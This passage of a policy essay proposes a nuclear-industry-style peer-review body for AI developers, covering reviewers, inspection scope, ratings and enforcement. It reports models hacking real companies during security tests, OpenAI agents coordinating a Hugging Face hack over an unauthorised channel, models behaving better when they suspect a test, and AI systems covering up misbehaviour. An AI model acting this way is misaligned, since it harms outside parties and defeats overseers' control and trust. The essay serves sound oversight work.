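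The board needs more independence than INPO's board of member executives. With five members, three executives who share a weakness could outvote the other two. Giving outside directors a majority of the votes would prevent this, though the developers might then trust the body less with their secrets.

### Reviewers and their conflicts of interest

Developers could lend each other reviewers without giving up much staff time. Suppose five developers each receive one two-week visit a year from eight people. That takes 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 person-weeks a year, or 16 from each developer. Secrecy is a greater difficulty than staffing. In November, Anthropic redacted information because it might speed up its competitors, and reviewers from those competitors would see it.

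A reviewer from a competitor also gains if the developer under review has to delay a product, especially if the reviewer owns shares in the competitor. Anthropic requires its outside evaluators to hold no equity in Anthropic. A mutual review body would have to extend that rule to shares in competitors, and most employees of AI developers would not meet it.

The founders could divide the work between permanent and borrowed staff. Permanent staff, who would have sold any shares in developers, would examine training methods and unreleased models. Borrowed staff would examine how the company handles incidents, isolates its tests and decides whether to follow its safety team's advice. This keeps much of the benefit of peer review, because someone who runs the same kind of test every week knows which steps people skip. Brundage and colleagues also call for a waiting period before people move between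 auditing and industry, in either direction, and OpenAI's protocols include one.

The choice of reviewers matters as much as the rules. OpenAI must approve every Transluce employee who joins the pilot. It can reasonably screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest, but a developer could use the same power to keep out a severe critic. A mutual body could let a member object to a reviewer for stated reasons and leave the decision to someone outside the company. An evaluator that hopes a developer will buy it also has little reason to embarrass that developer. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

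More reviewers would not have helped much at Davis-Besse if they had all believed that hot deposits stay dry. The AI industry has a small circle of evaluators, and METR alone has reviewed four leading developers. If METR has a blind spot, several companies' reviews may share it. Each review team should include someone with different assumptions, such as an accident investigator from aviation or an academic who doubts the usual safety tests. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests pairing a large accounting firm with AI specialists. The accountants could trace a company's statements back to the evidence, but someone else would have to question the science.

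Reviewers also become targets for thieves. METR reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A body that collected five developers' secrets would be a far more attractive target, so its reviewers should read the most sensitive material on the developers' premises and leave it there.

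### What to inspect

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough: a dangerous model can do harm inside the company long before customers see it, the risk depends on the company's procedures as well as the model, and a model may detect that it is being tested. METR's four-company review and Brundage and colleagues' proposal both cover the whole organisation, as INPO's reviews do.

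WANO's reviews before Fukushima are a warning against too narrow a scope. An AI review should cover at least four areas, and in each the reviewers should see the thing itself:

- **Models.** Reviewers run their own tests on the versions in use inside the company and on versions saved during training.
- **Security.** They try to reach something they should not be able to reach, under agreed limits, as well as reading the security policy.
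- **Internal use.** They take a random sample of what AI agents did last month, and try to slip a harmless but forbidden action past the monitors.
- **Management.** They pick a recent release, find the person who argued most strongly against it, and ask that person what happened next.

In the test at OpenAI in October, the two researchers found by direct inspection that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the part of training in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI now monitors all such runs of its most capable models. A reviewer who read only a description of the monitoring system could easily have assumed that it covered those runs. Similarly, the auditors at Davis-Besse read that staff had cleaned the reactor head and did not watch the tape.

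Reviewers therefore need to choose what they look at. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. A mutual review body could also treat an unexplained refusal as a finding.

Interviews need different protection. Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule stops a reviewer from publishing gossip, but it also gives the employer a say over what its staff reveal. INPO's practice of keeping interviews confidential is a better form of protection. The reviewer can use an employee's remark to decide where to look, then publish only what it finds there.

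### The standard

Homewood and colleagues distinguish between compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its own safety framework, and adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough. Compliance is easier to judge, but can still be difficult. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But the two disagreed, on the same evidence, about whether the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR thought it plausible that they had.

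Adequacy is harder still to judge. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to take control. A model can also do well on a safety test because its training taught it to pass that kind of test. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that people are discussing audits before anyone knows what to audit against. The 2025 cross-tests raised a simple version of this problem. A model that refuses 70 per cent of questions makes fewer errors but is less useful, and the two companies had no agreed standard for the right balance.

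This is a reason to start with a narrow standard. Developers can already agree that security tests should not reach real companies, that monitoring should cover every internal agent, and that somebody with the power to stop a release should hear the case against it. Reviewers could grade those points firmly and describe the rest without grading it. They should also publish their methods wherever security allows, so outsiders can find mistakes in them. INPO never had to publish its methods, but its reviewers were judging pumps, procedures and crews that engineers already understood fairly well.

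Members should not be able to change the standard for themselves between visits. A committee that includes outsiders could revise the standard, perhaps twice a year, and a member that objected would have to explain why in writing.

### How often to visit, and what to do in between

The two-year cycle of nuclear reviews would be far too slow for AI developers. A pump inspected in January is much the same in June, but an AI developer may have replaced its best model by then. If a developer finishes a new model every three months, reviewers who come every two years would see only one model in eight. Even the yearly review that Homewood and colleagues suggest would cover only one in four.

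Brundage and colleagues propose periodic visits to review management and safety culture, which change slowly. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated checks would track what changes from day to day. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when they no longer apply. For example, a team that approves a company's monitoring of one model might state that its approval lapses when the company gives the model new tools or finishes a more capable one.

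Davis-Besse's good record led to much lighter inspection, which a review body for AI developers should avoid. Such a body will be tempted to spend its time on the developer with the worst reputation. It could guarantee every member a full visit each year, whatever its record, and choose one member by lot each year for a much deeper one.

Between visits, one person should be responsible for looking for connections between weak warning signs, starting with a list of unexplained conditions like the one INPO required after Davis-Besse. An AI developer's list might include a monitor that raises more false alarms than it used to, a test score that jumped for no known reason, and agents that sometimes stop writing out their reasoning.

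The list should also include things that staff think they can explain, with a forecast for each explanation. If engineers blame a faulty update for the false alarms, for example, the forecast is that the alarms will stop when they replace it. The person who keeps the list writes down the date and checks whether the forecast was right. If it was wrong, the engineers reconsider their explanation, and the body's analysts look for the same sign at other developers.

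### Ratings

INPO uses rankings to put pressure on chief executives, whereas METR tried not to invite comparisons in its four-company review. With so few companies, a ranking would be hard to keep secret, and the top company would want to advertise it. Managers would then have even more reason to prepare for the review and hide anything that might lower their score.

A single score also hides too much, as Davis-Besse's did. Separate grades for models, security, internal use and management would show the chief executive where the weakness is. If the reviewers think several small findings point to a serious decline, they should say so in a one-page letter, whatever the grades are. INPO never gave FirstEnergy's leaders such a warning.

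Reviewers should also grade their own confidence. Brundage and colleagues describe four assurance levels, which rise as auditors gain access and depend less on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The best reviews so far reach only the lowest level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out the top two. A good grade from a team that saw only selected documents should be labeled as such, or readers will trust it too much.

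### Who sees the findings

Homewood and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the details privately to those who need them. The nuclear industry similarly shares details privately, but publishing a summary would improve on its practice. This arrangement would also protect the interviews.

| Reader | What it would receive |
|---|---|
| Chief executive and board | The full report, directly from the reviewers |
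| Other members | Lessons they can use, without trade secrets or names of staff |
| Regulator | Every serious finding, within days, and the right to keep a copy |
| Public | Scope, grades, access refused, serious findings still open, and a description of any redactions |

The board should get its copy directly rather than through management, since managers may mislead the board, as they did at Philadelphia Electric. At OpenAI, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes to that committee. This is a good arrangement for a single company, and a mutual body could ask the same of every member.

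The table's rule on sharing findings with a regulator is the greatest departure from INPO's arrangement with the NRC. Staff may speak less freely if they know that a regulator will read the findings. Sharing only serious findings, without identifying who said what, would keep most conversations private. The founders would also have to choose which government office receives the findings, since no American agency yet has the powers over AI that the NRC has over nuclear plants.

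The public version should include redaction statements like METR's. METR states whether a company removed anything important to its conclusions and, where it can, describes the kind of evidence that is missing. Anthropic now makes the final decision about which information falls into a protected category, but developers should not have that power. A retired judge with technical advisers could decide disputed cases within a week or two.

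### When a member does nothing

In the time that Philadelphia Electric resisted INPO, an AI developer could train several new models. The steps therefore have to follow one another much faster, for example:

1. The chief executive answers a serious finding within two weeks and names the person who will deal with it.
2. The reviewers return after 60 days to see whether the remedy works.
3. If it does not, they meet the board without the chief executive present.
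4. After 90 days they publish the fact that a serious finding is still open, and the regulator decides what to do about it.
5. A member that still refuses loses its membership, and the body announces why.

These periods are only suggestions, and an urgent danger should be reported to the regulator the same day. Expulsion is the weakest step on the list because it frees a bad developer from inspection and works only if customers, insurers or the government value membership.

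A member can also commit to delaying certain actions, such as releasing a model, until it complies in the most important areas, as in Homewood and colleagues' more demanding options. If each developer makes this promise separately and in public, competitors avoid the antitrust problems that would arise from agreeing to keep one another's products off the market.

Publicity alone has some effect, since METR's criticism in May led Anthropic to plan changes to its report. But changing a report is much easier than changing how a company trains or releases its models, and no case yet shows an outside reviewer getting a developer to make that kind of change against its will.

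### A worked example: tests that reached real companies

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

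Those dates are when the public learned of the cases, and they do not show whether a prompt warning from one developer would have prevented another's accident. But three competitors had similar accidents, and nuclear operators share operating experience to prevent such repetition.

Suppose a mutual body had existed and Anthropic had reported its first case to it within three days. The body's analysts would remove anything that could help an attacker or a competitor, then tell the other members that a model had left a security test because of a mistake in the set-up and had kept going although it had signs that the target was real. Their report would make five recommendations, and reviewers would check at the next visit what each member had done about them.

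| Recommendation | What a developer could show on paper | What reviewers would do |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm before every security test that the model cannot reach real systems | A signed form | Pick a test that day and watch someone who did not build it try the connection |
| Search past tests for earlier escapes | A statement that staff found none | Ask how they searched, then read a random sample of the original records |
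| Train and test models to stop when a target seems real | A good score on a familiar test | Try new scenarios that the developer has not seen |
| Detect and stop an escape while it is happening | A diagram of the alarm system | Stage a harmless escape and time the response |
| Warn the affected company and the other members | A written policy | Compare the dates of discovery, warning and report in past cases |

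The middle column contains the kind of evidence that satisfied reviewers at Davis-Besse.

Reviewers would ask each developer different questions. Anthropic would have to show that its newer models no longer discount signs that a target is real, because repairing the connection does not change how the models behave. Google would explain whether its three cases had one cause or several. Meta, which had one case reported in the news, would explain how it knew there were no others. Reviewers would carry out the same search at developers that had reported no cases, because those developers may not have looked for any.

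A random sample of tests is likely to miss rare escapes to the internet. If 2 per cent of a developer's tests had reached the internet, a sample of 100 would contain at least one of them about 87 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If only one test in 1,000 had, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. To find such rare cases, reviewers would need to search all the records automatically and use the sample to check that the search works.

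A serious case may need its own investigation as well. In July OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research then spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done, as described in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigation needed OpenAI's consent. Members of a mutual body could agree in advance to admit such a team after any similar event, before people forget what happened or delete the records.

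### Models that suspect a test

In the security tests, models treated real companies as part of a simulation. Reviewers also have to worry about the opposite problem, in which a model recognises a test and behaves better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour.

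Nuclear reviewers face this problem only with people, since the equipment works the same whether or not INPO is there. At Davis-Besse, anyone who removed the boric acid crust would have seen the damage.

Someone reviewing an AI model, by contrast, cannot simply trust good behaviour in a test, even with direct access to the model. The reviewer can look at what the model did in ordinary work, when it had less reason to suspect a test. Versions saved during training may show when a behaviour first appeared. Researchers can also read the model's chain of thought for signs that it suspects a test, or study its internal activity, as Goodfire does. Apollo Research's pilot combines several of these methods. It will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such subversion, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether the reasoning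 behind it would be detectable.

Each method can fail. A model may not write down its suspicion, and records of ordinary work are useful only if they are complete. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said developers should protect their monitoring tools as a critical part of their security. Reviewers should therefore check early in a visit whether the developer's AI agents can alter the records under review.
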